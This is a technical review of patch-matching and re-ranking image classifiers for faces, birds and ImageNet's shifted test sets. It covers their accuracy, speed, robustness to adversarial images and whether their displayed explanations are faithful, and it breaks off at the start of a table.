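Phan and co-authors replaced the optimal transport step of DeepFace-EMD with a small transformer in *Fast and Interpretable Face Identification for Out-Of-Distribution Data Using Vision Transformers* (2023). It scores a pair of faces as follows:

1. The existing ArcFace network, which training leaves unchanged, turns each face into an 8 by 8 grid of patch embeddings.
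2. The system joins the two grids into one list of 128 patches, with two extra entries as markers, and adds a learned code for each position.
3. In a single transformer layer, every patch collects information from all the patches of both faces.
4. Two separate linear layers turn each face's patches into an embedding of 512 numbers.
5. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.

ArcFace alone gives a face the same embedding whatever it is compared with. Here the embedding depends on the other face too.

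The training set contained two million pairs, half of them showing the same person, drawn from 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. Phan and co-authors tested whether the design could tell if two photographs of masked faces show the same person. The two-image transformer was right 73.00% of the time and ArcFace 70.75%, while transformers that processed each face separately on top of ArcFace's patches stayed below 58%. Accuracy also depended on the training objective. Step 4 gives each face its own embedding, so the transformer can learn with the same identity-based objective as ArcFace. A variant with a single same-or-different output reached only 56.88%.

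For identification, the system takes ArcFace's 100 nearest candidates and combines the scores the way DeepFace-EMD does. The table shows how often the top-ranked candidate was the right person. CALFW and AgeDB contain photographs of people at different ages, and TALFW contains photographs altered to fool face recognition.

| | ArcFace alone, % | EMD re-ranking, % | Transformer re-ranking, % |
|---|---|---|---|
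| CALFW, masks | 95.58 | 99.79 | 99.29 |
| CALFW, sunglasses | 51.11 | 54.95 | 54.00 |
| AgeDB, masks | 96.31 | 99.84 | 99.28 |
| AgeDB, sunglasses | 84.64 | 87.06 | 86.75 |
| TALFW, attacked | 93.49 | 96.64 | 94.03 |

The transformer came close to the EMD on hidden faces but achieved only about a sixth of the EMD's gain on attacked ones. It also ranked the rest of the list less well than the EMD did. On masked CALFW faces, R-precision was 51.59% for ArcFace alone, 56.77% with the EMD and 51.00% with the transformer. On masked AgeDB faces, the transformer lowered it from 39.22% to 33.93%. This matters little when a system only names the person in the top photograph, but a classifier that takes a vote over 20 neighbors depends on the whole top of the list.

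In return, the transformer is faster. It re-ranked candidates for 11,914 masked queries in 24.33 seconds, against 53.35 for the EMD. Phan and co-authors claim a speedup of almost three times on AgeDB, but their appendix lists 10,409 queries with sunglasses for the transformer and 16,409 for the EMD. The difference may be a typing error. If it isn't, the speedup per query is about 1.7 times. The transformer still has to process every candidate again for each new query, because the candidate's final embedding depends on the query. Methods that embed each face separately can store their results, and they remain the fastest.

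### Re-ranking classes instead of neighbors

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, changed what the second stage sorts. PCNN stands for Probable-Class Nearest Neighbors. The system starts with the predictions of an ordinary trained classifier:

1. The classifier gives every class a probability, and the system keeps the ten most probable classes.
2. In each of the ten, it finds the training image nearest to the query.
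3. The comparator scores the query against each of these ten images, from 0 (different class) to 1 (same class).
4. The system multiplies each class's probability by the comparator's score, and the class with the largest product wins.

Each class contributes one image to the shortlist, so a wrong class can't fill it as parachutes did in the earlier voting example. The ceiling on accuracy is also high, because the right class is among the ten most probable for 98.64% of CUB's test photographs and for more than 99% in two similar collections, one of 196 car models and one of 120 dog breeds.

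The comparator takes 49 patch embeddings and a summary vector for each photograph. Self-attention layers process each photograph separately, and cross-attention layers pass information between them. Four fully connected layers then turn the two summary vectors into the score.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues pair each training photograph with the ten most similar images of its own class and with the nearest image from each of the nine other classes in the classifier's top ten. This gives 113,886 pairs for birds, 154,736 for cars and 228,000 for dogs. The nine negative pairs are hard negatives, chosen to reflect the classifier's likely mistakes. When the researchers drew negatives from random species instead, accuracy on birds fell from 88.59% to 86.55%.

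One of their examples is a photograph of a lazuli bunting that ResNet-50 mistook for an indigo bunting. These are the four most probable classes:

| | ResNet-50 probability | Comparator score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue grosbeak | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Lazuli bunting | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Florida jay | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The lazuli bunting moves from third place to first. The classifier's probabilities still affect the ranking. If the comparator had given the blue grosbeak 0.70, the grosbeak would have ranked first, with a final score of 0.17 against 0.16, even though the comparator scored the lazuli bunting higher. The comparator often outweighs the classifier because many of its scores are close to 0 or 1. In another example, ResNet-50 gave 89% to an Aston Martin and 5% to the correct Ferrari, but the Ferrari ranked first because the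 comparator gave the Aston Martin 0.00 and the Ferrari 0.99.

### Gains on birds, cars and dogs

Every method in this table uses a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist for birds and on ImageNet for cars and dogs, then fine-tuned on each dataset. The figures are the percentage of test photographs labeled correctly.

| | Birds (CUB) | Cars | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 85.46 | 87.48 | 85.56 |
| EMD-Corr | 84.98 | 87.40 | 85.57 |
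| CHM-Corr | 83.27 | 85.03 | 85.59 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.83 | 89.73 | 85.82 |
| Top ten classes, comparator score only | 87.72 | 89.90 | 83.39 |
| Top ten classes, product (PCNN) | 88.59 | 91.06 | 86.31 |

On dogs, the comparator's ranking was worse than the classifier's, but the product of their scores still beat both. The gain was larger when the classifier was weaker. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 62.98% on birds, and re-ranking with a comparator built on it raised that to 74.46%.

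Part of PCNN's lead over EMD-Corr comes from starting with a trained classifier instead of kNN. For a closer comparison, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues kept the 20-neighbor vote and replaced only the cosine similarity with the comparator's score. Accuracy rose to 86.88% on birds and 88.90% on cars but fell to 82.33% on dogs, so a learned comparator is not always better than a fixed rule.

They also replaced the comparator with fixed rules. Ranking the ten bird species by the EMD between patches gave 54.83% accuracy, and ranking by cosine similarity gave 60.20%, both far below the classifier's 85.83%. These figures are hard to reconcile with kNN's 85.46%. Picking the most similar of the ten images is almost the same as kNN with one neighbor, and reducing the vote from 20 neighbors to one shouldn't normally lower accuracy by 25 points. The test may therefore understate how accurate a fixed rule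 can be.

Cross-attention accounts for little of the gain. With the embeddings frozen and no attention layers, the comparator's scores alone gave 83.76% on birds. Training the embeddings as well raised this to 87.31%, and adding self-attention and cross-attention raised it to 87.72%, a further gain of 0.41 points, or about 24 photographs. The main text attributes the larger step to the attention layers, but the full sequence in the appendix shows that it came from training the embeddings. The accuracy of the full system varied by about as much as the final gain, from 88.42% to 88.82%, across three training runs that differed only in random seed.

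The retrained embeddings also explain how one comparator could improve classifiers it had not trained with. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet scored 60.22% on birds by itself and 83.60% with the comparator built on the iNaturalist network. Most of that gain probably comes from adding a much better bird network to a weak one. The comparator's scores alone reached 84.38%, so multiplying them by the weak classifier's probabilities slightly reduced accuracy.

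PCNN took about 65 seconds to process 1,000 bird queries, about 30 times less than EMD-Corr, while ResNet-50 alone took 9 seconds. Part of the speedup over EMD-Corr comes from making ten comparisons per query instead of 50. Skipping classes to which the classifier gave less than 1% probability cut the comparisons to about 2.5 per query and the time to 29 seconds, and lowered accuracy by only 0.08 points.

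### Comparators on current embeddings

Searches for one particular object still need a second stage, even with newer networks. *Locality Preserving Markovian Transition for Instance Retrieval* (2025) argues that models trained on images and text favor broad concepts, so a search for the Eiffel Tower may return related pictures without separating very similar ones. The learned re-ranker AMES compares the local descriptors of two images in a transformer. On the *ILIAS* benchmark, it raised the mean average precision of a SigLIP ranking from 28.9 to 35.6, about a quarter of the gain possible with perfect re-ranking. The two other methods that re-ranked with local descriptors reached 30.5 and 32.5. Another method used only whole-image embeddings, expanded the query with its nearest results and searched again, which raised the score to 33.7.

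AMES doesn't score images by patches alone either. *Patch-wise Retrieval* (2025) combines AMES's local score with the whole-image similarity and chooses the weighting by grid search. These tests measure how well a method finds the same object, so they don't show how much AMES would help label a species or a breed. The closest result for classification is Geirhos and colleagues' test of Gemini as the second stage.

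### What the score no longer shows

Users can see all five patch pairs behind an EMD-Corr score, whereas the comparator in PCNN gives the lazuli bunting 0.98 without indicating whether the plumage, the beak or the branch produced the number. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues classify PCNN as a method that compares whole images, not patches, and note that it shows how the labels were re-ranked but not how the classifier first predicted them. Users see one neighbor from each probable class, which helped people judge birds better than seeing neighbors from only the winning class, but the display marks no patches.

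Attention weights describe only one step of the calculation, so they don't fully substitute for the missing pairs. In PCNN, most of the gain came from the retrained embeddings and the final fully connected layers, which an attention map would leave out. In the face transformer, the linear layers after the attention step could discount a patch that received a high weight. Phan and co-authors found that the raw attention maps gave users little information, so they showed heatmaps of how strongly each patch resembled the other face's average embedding, though the score doesn't depend on those heatmaps.

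*R2Former* (2023) reports a more encouraging result for a re-ranking transformer that recognizes places in photographs. The 20 pairs with the highest attention were mostly correct matches. Even so, the paper describes the model as less explainable than RANSAC, a geometric check in which the matches that fit one transformation determine the result. A pair can be a correct match and still have no effect on the score. Testing its effect would require hiding the pair and computing the score again.

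In PCNN, retraining the embeddings on hard pairs mattered far more than attention, so EMD-Corr could use the retrained embeddings and keep its sum over five visible pairs. If this raised its accuracy on birds from 84.98% to close to the comparator's 87.72%, EMD-Corr would gain most of the benefit of learning, and users could still check its score.

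## Accuracy on shifted data

Nguyen and colleagues report that their classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, beat ResNet-50 by one to four percentage points on shifted images. Both replace the network's last layer with a vote among neighbors and also re-rank those neighbors by their patches, so the gain could come from either change or both. Comparing all the methods with plain kNN, which has the vote but no patch matching, separates the two effects.

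### The four test sets

In every test, the classifiers use the ImageNet version of ResNet-50 and search the ordinary ImageNet training photographs. Only the queries change:

- ImageNet-R has 30,000 images from 200 ImageNet classes. Most are artworks, from cartoons to video-game graphics.
- ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 black-and-white sketches, about 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
- DAmageNet has 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with added noise, which its makers designed to fool classifiers.
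- Adversarial Patch has the 50,000 validation photographs with a round sticker on each, designed to make ResNet-50 label everything "toaster".

Nguyen and colleagues generated the stickers with publicly available code. Each sticker covers 5% of the picture and overlaps between four and nine of the 49 patches, depending on its position. The code adjusted the sticker's pixels up to 500 times per photograph, aiming for a 90% "toaster" probability from ResNet-50. It did not use the kNN vote or the patch matching to design the stickers.

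### Splitting the gains

The table gives the percentage of images that each method labeled correctly.

| | ResNet-50 | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary photographs | 76.13 | 74.77 | 74.93 | 74.40 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.17 | 36.18 | 37.75 | 37.62 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.09 | 24.72 | 25.36 | 25.61 |
| DAmageNet | 5.93 | 7.59 | 8.16 | 8.10 |
| Adversarial Patch | 55.04 | 59.30 | 59.43 | 59.86 |

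Subtracting the columns gives the share of each gain, in percentage points, that comes from the vote and from the matching.

| | Vote (kNN over ResNet-50) | EMD matching (EMD-Corr over kNN) | CHM matching (CHM-Corr over kNN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | +0.01 | +1.57 | +1.44 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.63 | +0.64 | +0.89 |
| DAmageNet | +1.66 | +0.57 | +0.51 |
| Adversarial Patch | +4.26 | +0.13 | +0.56 |

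On average, the vote adds 1.64 points and patch matching adds another 0.73 with EMD or 0.85 with CHM, so about two thirds of the total gain comes from the vote. The largest gain, on Adversarial Patch, comes almost entirely from the vote, while the gain on ImageNet-R comes entirely from the matching.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that kNN does well on unusual images because it "looks back" at the training examples. A simpler explanation for the sticker result is that the attack raised the toaster score computed by ResNet-50's last layer, which kNN doesn't use. An embedding that this layer scores as a toaster may still be closer to the embeddings of hen photographs than to those of toaster photographs. If so, kNN did well because the attack was aimed at a different classifier, and a sticker designed against kNN might work much better.

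The paper illustrates the benefit of patch matching with a photograph of a hen and a sticker. kNN labels it "toaster", but EMD-Corr matches the hen's head and neck to other hens and labels it correctly. EMD-Corr's net gain over kNN on this set is only about 65 images out of 50,000, so such cases are either rare or largely offset by images that only kNN gets right. With the sticker, accuracy is lower than on ordinary photographs by 15.47 points for kNN, 15.50 for EMD-Corr and 14.54 for CHM-Corr.

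On DAmageNet, the best method still mislabels almost 92% of the images. The noise affects the whole image, which leaves no clean patches to match. The right class is also probably missing from many of the shortlists.

Matching helped most on ImageNet-R, perhaps because its artworks have plain or stylized backgrounds unlike those in any training photograph. This difference lowers whole-image similarity, and the importance weights reduce the effect. However, sketches also have plain backgrounds, and matching helped only about half as much on them.

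### Smaller tests and sampling error

Nguyen and colleagues also ran smaller tests on 5,000 images per set. Three of the sets are new here. ObjectNet has photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. ImageNet-A has photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 mislabels them. ImageNet-C adds artificial damage to ordinary photographs, and these tests used only the mildest level of damage.

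| | ResNet-50 | kNN | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 35.68 | 34.60 | 35.66 | 36.18 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.84 | 23.92 | 24.40 | 25.28 |
| DAmageNet | 6.38 | 8.92 | 9.72 | 9.06 |
| ObjectNet | 36.54 | 34.80 | 36.56 | 35.60 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet-C, noise | 59.56 | 59.62 | 59.70 | 59.62 |
| ImageNet-C, blur | 66.12 | 65.68 | 65.68 | 65.68 |

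In this comparison, kNN is less accurate than ResNet-50 by 1.08 points on ImageNet-R and 1.74 points on ObjectNet. EMD matching recovers almost exactly this difference, so EMD-Corr is about as accurate as ResNet-50 on both sets. Nearest-neighbor voting is therefore not always more accurate on shifted images.

To judge which differences could be chance, note that the methods label the same images. Only the images that one method gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If these make up a share $d$ of $n$ images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

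$$\sqrt{d / n}$$

If exactly one of kNN and EMD-Corr is correct on a share $d$ of 5% to 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 0.3 to 0.45 points for 5,000 images and 0.10 to 0.14 points for 50,000. Differences of less than two standard errors could easily be chance. By that test, EMD-Corr's gains on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet are real even in the small samples, but its 0.13-point gain on the full Adversarial Patch set may not be. Its 0.57-point gain on the full DAmageNet set also passes, because the two methods label so few of those images correctly that $d$ can't exceed 16%, which gives a standard error of at most 0.18 points.

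The gain from EMD matching on ImageNet-R is fairly stable, at 1.57 points on the full set and 1.06 on the 5,000-image subset. EMD-Corr's lead over ResNet-50, however, falls from 1.58 points to −0.02. Even if those two methods differ on 15% of the images, the drop is almost three standard errors, so the subset may not have been a random sample. The standard error formula also covers only the variation from the choice of test images. All these results come from one ResNet-50, and a differently trained network could change them by more.

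The ImageNet-A scores are weak evidence about robustness. ResNet-50 scores zero because the dataset was built from photographs it misclassifies. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) shows typical examples, photographs of candles that a ResNet-50 assigns to other classes. Any method that differs a little from ResNet-50 will label a few of the dataset's photographs correctly, and EMD-Corr's score of 0.50% amounts to 25 photographs.

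The methods have nearly the same accuracy on images with mild noise or blur. The three nearest-neighbor methods each classify 3,284 of the 5,000 blurred images correctly. The identical counts may be a coincidence or a copying error.

### Birds with unsuitable embeddings

Nguyen and colleagues treat the CUB results as further evidence that matching helps when conditions are unfamiliar. With the ImageNet embeddings, EMD matching classified about 320 more photographs correctly, a 5.57-point gain that is far too large to be chance. With the iNaturalist embeddings, it classified 28 fewer correctly, a 0.48-point loss that could be chance.

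This shift is different because only the network's training data is foreign to the task, and the query photographs come from the same collection as the bird photographs that the system searches. The result suggests that comparing patches helps when the embeddings separate the classes poorly, but it doesn't show that it helps when the queries look unusual. The benefit also depends on the matching method. CHM-Corr did worse than kNN with the same embeddings, although the paper concludes that both classifiers consistently beat kNN in unfamiliar conditions.

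### Covered, cropped and attacked faces

The largest gains are in face identification. Phan and Nguyen tested DeepFace-EMD on several kinds of altered photographs, using three unmodified face recognition networks, ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet.

The tests below use Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the 4,069 attacked photographs of TALFW, MLFW, and CFP. MLFW contains 11,959 LFW-style photographs of people in masks. CFP shows 500 people from the front and in profile, and for some tests Phan and Nguyen used software to draw masks or black sunglasses on the frontal photographs. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right person came first, and the gain in percentage points for each network.

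| Query faces | ArcFace alone | ArcFace re-ranked | ArcFace gain | CosFace gain | FaceNet gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, ordinary | 98.48 | 98.60 | +0.12 | – | – |
| LFW, cropped | 87.35 | 96.16 | +8.81 | – | – |
| MLFW, masks | 39.79 | 48.23 | +8.44 | – | – |
| TALFW, attacked | 93.49 | 96.64 | +3.15 | +2.58 | +1.93 |
| CFP, masks | 96.65 | 99.78 | +3.13 | +1.70 | +13.52 |
| CFP, sunglasses | 91.54 | 94.06 | +2.52 | −6.50 | +5.96 |
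| CFP, cropped | 91.34 | 97.96 | +6.62 | +15.16 | +2.14 |
| CFP, in profile | 84.84 | 85.56 | +0.72 | 0.00 | +0.67 |

On CALFW, a collection of photos of people at different ages, re-ranking raised the three networks' accuracy on faces with sunglasses by 3.4 to 4.5 points. On CFP, it lowered CosFace's accuracy on faces with sunglasses from 88.72% to 82.22%, and the other two weighting schemes Phan and Nguyen tried also lowered it. This contradicts their statement that re-ranking helped every network with every type of occlusion.

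Training on masked faces is an alternative to re-ranking. Phan and Nguyen drew masks on about 415,000 training photographs, added the masked copies to the original training set and continued training ArcFace on the result. Without re-ranking, the retrained network identified 41.64% of the MLFW queries, compared with 39.79% for the original network. With re-ranking, the original network reached 48.23% and the retrained network 46.21%, so re-ranking raised accuracy by 8.44 points before the extra training and 4.57 points after it.

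Some of the other gains are probably inflated because the gallery contained the untouched original of each altered query. A masked photograph and its original have identical pixels around the eyes and forehead, which makes patch matching unrealistically easy. On AgeDB, another collection of photographs of people at different ages, re-ranking with masked queries raised ArcFace's top-1 accuracy from 96.15% to 99.84% but left R-precision at 39.22%. This would happen if re-ranking mostly moved the original photograph to the top and did little for the person's other photographs.

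In *MGFace*, Che, Trinh and colleagues (2026) removed the originals from the search results and retested DeepFace-EMD on LFW faces with artificial masks. FaceNet's accuracy rose 9.4 points, from 59.47% to 68.89%, compared with 19 points in Phan and Nguyen's test on masked CALFW faces. The two tests also used different photographs, so the originals may not account for the whole difference, but the gain is still substantial without them.

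On ordinary faces, re-ranking lowered FaceNet's accuracy from 95.62% to 94.76%. Che and colleagues therefore add a small classifier that predicts whether the person is wearing a mask, and re-rank only when it predicts one. They also replace optimal transport with the average similarity between each patch in the upper part of the query and the patch in the same position in the candidate. This gave 70.24% accuracy on masked faces, slightly higher than optimal transport, and cut the time for the whole test from 183 seconds to 8.

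### Why covered faces suit patch matching

Two properties of these face tests favor patch matching. The damage is local; a mask, for example, leaves the eyes and forehead intact. The software also aligns the faces, rotating and scaling each one to put its features in standard positions. Every visible part therefore has a clear counterpart in a photograph of the same person.

A mask can mislead a whole-image comparison. Suppose, for example, that each face has ten patches and a mask covers four of the query's. The six visible patches have a similarity of 1 to their counterparts in a photograph of the same person, and 0.5 to their counterparts in a photograph of a stranger. The stranger's gray beard fills four patches, each with a similarity of 0.3 to every mask patch. All other similarities are 0.

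Averaging the patches amounts to adding up all the pairs, as in the ibex example. The right person gets 6. The stranger gets 3 from the visible patches and $16 \times 0.3 = 4.8$ from the beard, 7.8 in all, and ranks first. (Dividing by the lengths of the embeddings narrows the gap but doesn't change the order.)

Optimal transport with equal weights matches each mask patch to the beard only once. The right person's total similarity is $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$, and the stranger's is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.42$, so the right person ranks first. If each patch is instead weighted by how much it resembles the other photograph as a whole, the mask patches get no weight against the right person's bare face, and the scores become 1 for the right person and 0.38 for the stranger. Real face networks use a trained linear layer instead of a plain average, but training mostly on uncovered faces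 does little to make that layer ignore masks.

Cropping misaligns the patches, but optimal transport still works because it can match patches in different positions. The same-position comparison in *MGFace* would probably fail on cropped images. When a face turns to the side, every visible patch changes and half the face disappears, and re-ranking added at most 0.72 points on CFP's profile photographs.

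The same reasoning explains the smaller gains on ImageNet's shifted sets. Sketches and DAmageNet's noise change every patch, and two photographs of hens don't line up the way two faces do. The sticker covers only part of the image, as a mask does, but it has features that ResNet-50 associates with toasters, whereas a mask resembles little in a gallery of bare faces. If the whole-image search brings toasters into the shortlist, the sticker's patches will get larger importance weights because they resemble those photographs, and the patch matching will then support the wrong label.

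### Stronger features

Patch matching helped less when the features were better suited to the task, as in the tests with retrained ArcFace and bird-trained embeddings. Phan and Nguyen also ran a verification test on MLFW, where the system must decide whether two photographs show the same person. Patch matching raised the accuracy of three networks from 74.85% to 76.50%, from 82.87% to 87.17%, and from 90.60% to 91.17%. The strongest network gained least, but the middle one gained most.

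Better networks improve accuracy on shifted images by much more than patch matching did in 2022. *DINOv3* reports gains over DINOv2 of 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet, with a simple classifier trained on each network's features. On the same three datasets, patch matching added between 0.5 and 1.8 points to kNN with ResNet-50. The two improvements could still add up, because a better embedding gives re-ranking both a better shortlist and better patch features.

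The patch features of current networks also seem robust to image damage. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) tested how accurately networks find matching points under adverse conditions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was the most accurate on average, at 60.84%, and combining Stable Diffusion with DINOv2 raised this to 61.98%. DINOv2 had the highest relative robustness, 92.25%, and its internal features changed less than those of the other networks. These results make it more likely that a patch-matching classifier would find the right patches in a noisy photograph, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether those matches lead to the right label.

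Recent work on similar classifiers has focused on ordinary test photographs. *Keypoint Counting Classifiers* (Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2025) presents one that works with any well-trained vision transformer. It separates the object from the background, divides it into segments, and matches segments in the query and the labeled examples that are each other's nearest neighbors. It then predicts the class with the most matches. Removing the background might help with stylized images, but the paper evaluates accuracy on photographs of birds, cars and pets.

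Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 comparison on shifted images with DINOv2 or DINOv3 embeddings. The experiment would only need to compare kNN with and without patch re-ranking, using the same network, on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, the two datasets where EMD matching clearly helped ResNet-50. If it added nothing there with DINOv3, the 2022 gains probably came from compensating for weak embeddings.

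### Attacks aimed at the search

None of the attacks described so far targeted patch matching. The sticker targeted ResNet-50's output, the DAmageNet images targeted ordinary classifiers, and the TALFW images targeted face verifiers. An attacker who knows the system could target either of its stages.

The first stage is easier to attack. *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN* (2019) describes a network that disrupts embedding search by making small, barely visible changes to the query. It worked on searches for landmarks, for the same pedestrian in different photographs, and for faces, where the paper concludes that the tested model had "almost no defence ability". The network could disrupt landmark search even when trained on unrelated images. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr build their shortlists with the same kind of search, so an attack that keeps the right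 class off the shortlist would make them fail however well the patches match.

CHM-Corr's second stage may be vulnerable because it scores each candidate by only its five most similar patch pairs. A sticker covering 5% of the picture can overlap five or more patches. If an attacker designed those patches to closely match patches of toasters, the sticker could supply all five pairs for every toaster on the shortlist. The hen's head and neck would still match other hens, but the sticker's matches might score higher. The original sticker in the hen photograph was a weaker test because its designer was trying to change only the network's output.

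*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) considers attacks on a related system that uses DINOv2 to detect defects. The system measures the distance from each patch of a test image to the nearest patch in a few normal reference images, then averages the largest 1% of these distances to score the image. As with the five-pair score, the result depends on a few patches, so an attacker can focus on a small part of the image. A fair test of a patch-matching classifier would optimize the noise or sticker jointly against the shortlist and the five-pair score, then compare the drop in accuracy with that from an equally strong attack on plain kNN.

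## Whether the displayed matches are the real reasons for the prediction

EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr choose five pairs of patches for each candidate, rank the candidates by those pairs, and then predict a label. Nguyen and colleagues claim that the explanations are faithful because of this order. They contrast it with an earlier study that displayed similar training images to explain a network's label. A separate search found those images after the prediction, so deleting them would not have changed the label.

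The released code fits this account. According to the README by Nguyen and colleagues, one function call returns both the score that ranks a candidate and the transport plan that the program draws on the images, so the program does not compute a separate explanation for display.

The displayed matches are part of the computation, but they faithfully explain the prediction only if changing them would change it. That depends on how much the rest of the computation determines the prediction without them.

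### From the shortlist to the vote

| Step | What determines the result | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist of 50 | Similarity of whole images | Nothing |
| Choice of pairs, EMD-Corr | All 2,401 pairs and the importance weights | The five pairs with the largest flows |
| Choice of pairs, CHM-Corr | A separate network, a threshold and the patch similarities | The five most similar pairs |
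| Score of one candidate | Its five pairs | Where the five pairs are, for up to five neighbors |
| Vote | The labels of the top 20 | The winner's share and up to five neighbors with the winning label |

The claim that the displayed matches are the real reasons for the prediction holds best for the score. Each candidate's score is a sum over only five patch pairs, with no whole-image distance added, so anyone with the five numbers for every candidate could redo the ranking. Nguyen and colleagues describe a study screen that showed users the query, the label, the confidence and the marked neighbors, but they mention no flows or similarities. Users could see which pairs produced a score but not whether one pair contributed most of it.

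In EMD-Corr, the five numbers also depend on patches outside the five pairs, because the importance weights must add up to 1. Suppose the query's beak has a raw importance score of 0.5, and the query's other 48 patches average 0.25. The beak then gets 0.5/12.5, or 4% of the weight. If the neighbor's background were more like the query's, so that the other 48 patches averaged 0.4, the beak's share would fall to 0.5/19.7, about 2.5%. If all of the beak's weight flows to the neighbor's beak in both cases, the pair's contribution to the score drops by more than a third, although neither beak has changed.

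CHM-Corr adds up plain similarities, so its score has no such hidden weights. But the displayed matches don't show why CHM, a separately trained network, paired those patches. In the earlier example, a beak resembled a twig more than it resembled another beak, but CHM paired the two beaks because the eyes beside them also matched. The user would see a line between the beaks but not the influence of the eyes.

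The vote depends on many more pairs than the user sees. The 20 voters have five pairs each, or 100 in total, and the user sees at most 25 of them, all from the winning class. The other 30 candidates scored too low to vote, based on another 150 pairs.

This matters most when the vote is close. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, kNN labeled a sketch of a trilobite, an extinct sea animal, "chainlink fence", while CHM-Corr labeled it correctly with two votes out of 20. The ten patch pairs on the two trilobite neighbors explain why those neighbors ranked highly. They don't explain why the other 18 votes were so scattered, which mattered just as much to the label. If any other class had received three votes, it would have won, however well the trilobites matched.

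When the vote is lopsided, the prediction may not depend on the displayed neighbors. Suppose 16 of the 20 voters carry the winning label and someone deletes all five displayed neighbors from the shortlist. The winner still has at least 11 votes, while a rival class has at most nine, even if it gets the four other votes and all five candidates that move up. So when the winner has 16 or more votes, no edit to the displayed neighbors' patches can change the label. Nguyen and colleagues' tables of confidence levels show how common this is. With EMD-Corr, the winner had at least 16 votes for 61% of ImageNet photographs and 52% of bird photographs. With CHM-Corr, the figures were 63% and 41%.

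A prediction supported by 20 neighbors can stay the same after five are removed, so editing only the neighbors will change few labels even if the matching works exactly as described. Editing the query is more informative because its patches are used to score every candidate.

The most important thing the displayed matches leave out is the shortlist. Whole-image similarity chooses it, and a class that fills 41 or more of its 50 places wins regardless of how the patches match. The user would still see up to 25 marked pairs, even though they could not have changed the label. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but anyone with the shortlists could count the cases from the labels.

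### What a patch embedding responds to

Even the five pairs are less specific than their boxes suggest, because in ResNet-50 a network cell's receptive field, the region of the image whose pixels can affect the cell's value, is much larger than the box.

The size of the window that a cell can respond to depends on the network's layout. The first filter covers 7 by 7 pixels, and the pooling step after it widens the window to 11 pixels. Each later 3-by-3 filter adds two steps of the current grid, and those steps grow from 4 pixels to 32 as the grid gets coarser. In the standard PyTorch version, the window is 35 pixels wide after the first stage, 91 after the second, 267 after the third and 427 after the fourth. The photograph is 224 pixels wide, so a cell near the middle of the last grid can respond to every pixel, but the box that the program draws for that cell covers 2% of the picture.

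A box on the beak shows that the embedding at the beak's position resembled an embedding in the neighbor. It doesn't prove that the beak's pixels made the embeddings similar, because the branch, the sky or the rest of the bird could have contributed. CHM's ResNet-101 has the same problem, because its window is more than 800 pixels wide by the end of its third stage. Newer networks such as DINOv2 have it too, because they are transformers, whose patches exchange information.

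Researchers have studied this problem mostly in part-prototype networks, a related family of classifiers. The best known, ProtoPNet (2019), learns a set of prototypes for each class and then replaces each one with the embedding of the closest patch from that class's training photographs. To classify a query, it finds the patch most similar to each prototype and adds up the similarities with learned weights. Its explanations show a patch of the query beside a patch of a training image, with the idea that "this looks like that". EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr make nearly the same comparison, between one late-layer cell in the query and one in a training photograph.

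*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) calculated the average share of the image that a cell can respond to. It was 100% for most of the networks in earlier part-prototype studies, and the lowest was about 70%, for VGG19.

They also criticize how ProtoPNet draws its boxes. ProtoPNet enlarges its small grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and outlines the top 5% of the values, which makes the result look much finer than the grid. This also assumes that each position in the grid corresponds to the same position in the photograph, which depends on the network's design. If a layer swapped the grid's rows and columns, the boxes would land in the wrong places. EMD-Corr avoids the false detail by outlining whole grid cells, and ResNet-50 keeps the positions in order, but each cell still has a wide receptive field, so its features can depend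 on parts of the photograph outside the outline.

Carmichael and colleagues set three requirements for part-prototype networks. Prototypes must correspond to actual image patches, they must be confined to parts of objects, and a linear rule or a simple decision tree must be able to describe the reasoning. EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr meet the first, since they compare the query with real training photographs, and come close to the third, since they sum five terms and then take a vote, but they fail the second. Carmichael and colleagues propose PixPNet, which uses networks with smaller receptive fields and outlines the exact region that each embedding depends on. They report that its accuracy is competitive with that of other part-prototype networks, so restricting receptive fields might work for patch matching too.

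### How much the pixels outside the box matter

A cell's receptive field contains every pixel that can affect it, but nearby pixels usually have more influence than distant ones. The practical question is therefore how much a match changes when the rest of the image changes.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured this on CUB's test photographs:

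1. They found the prototype that matched the photograph most strongly and drew the usual box around the match.
2. A search over 40 steps adjusted only the pixels outside the box so as to weaken the match.
3. They compared the strength of the match, its position and the predicted label before and after.

The match would not change if it depended only on what was in the box. The table gives results for four part-prototype networks built on ResNet-34 and for versions that Sacha and colleagues retrained to reduce the problem.

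| | Fall in match strength, % | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|---|
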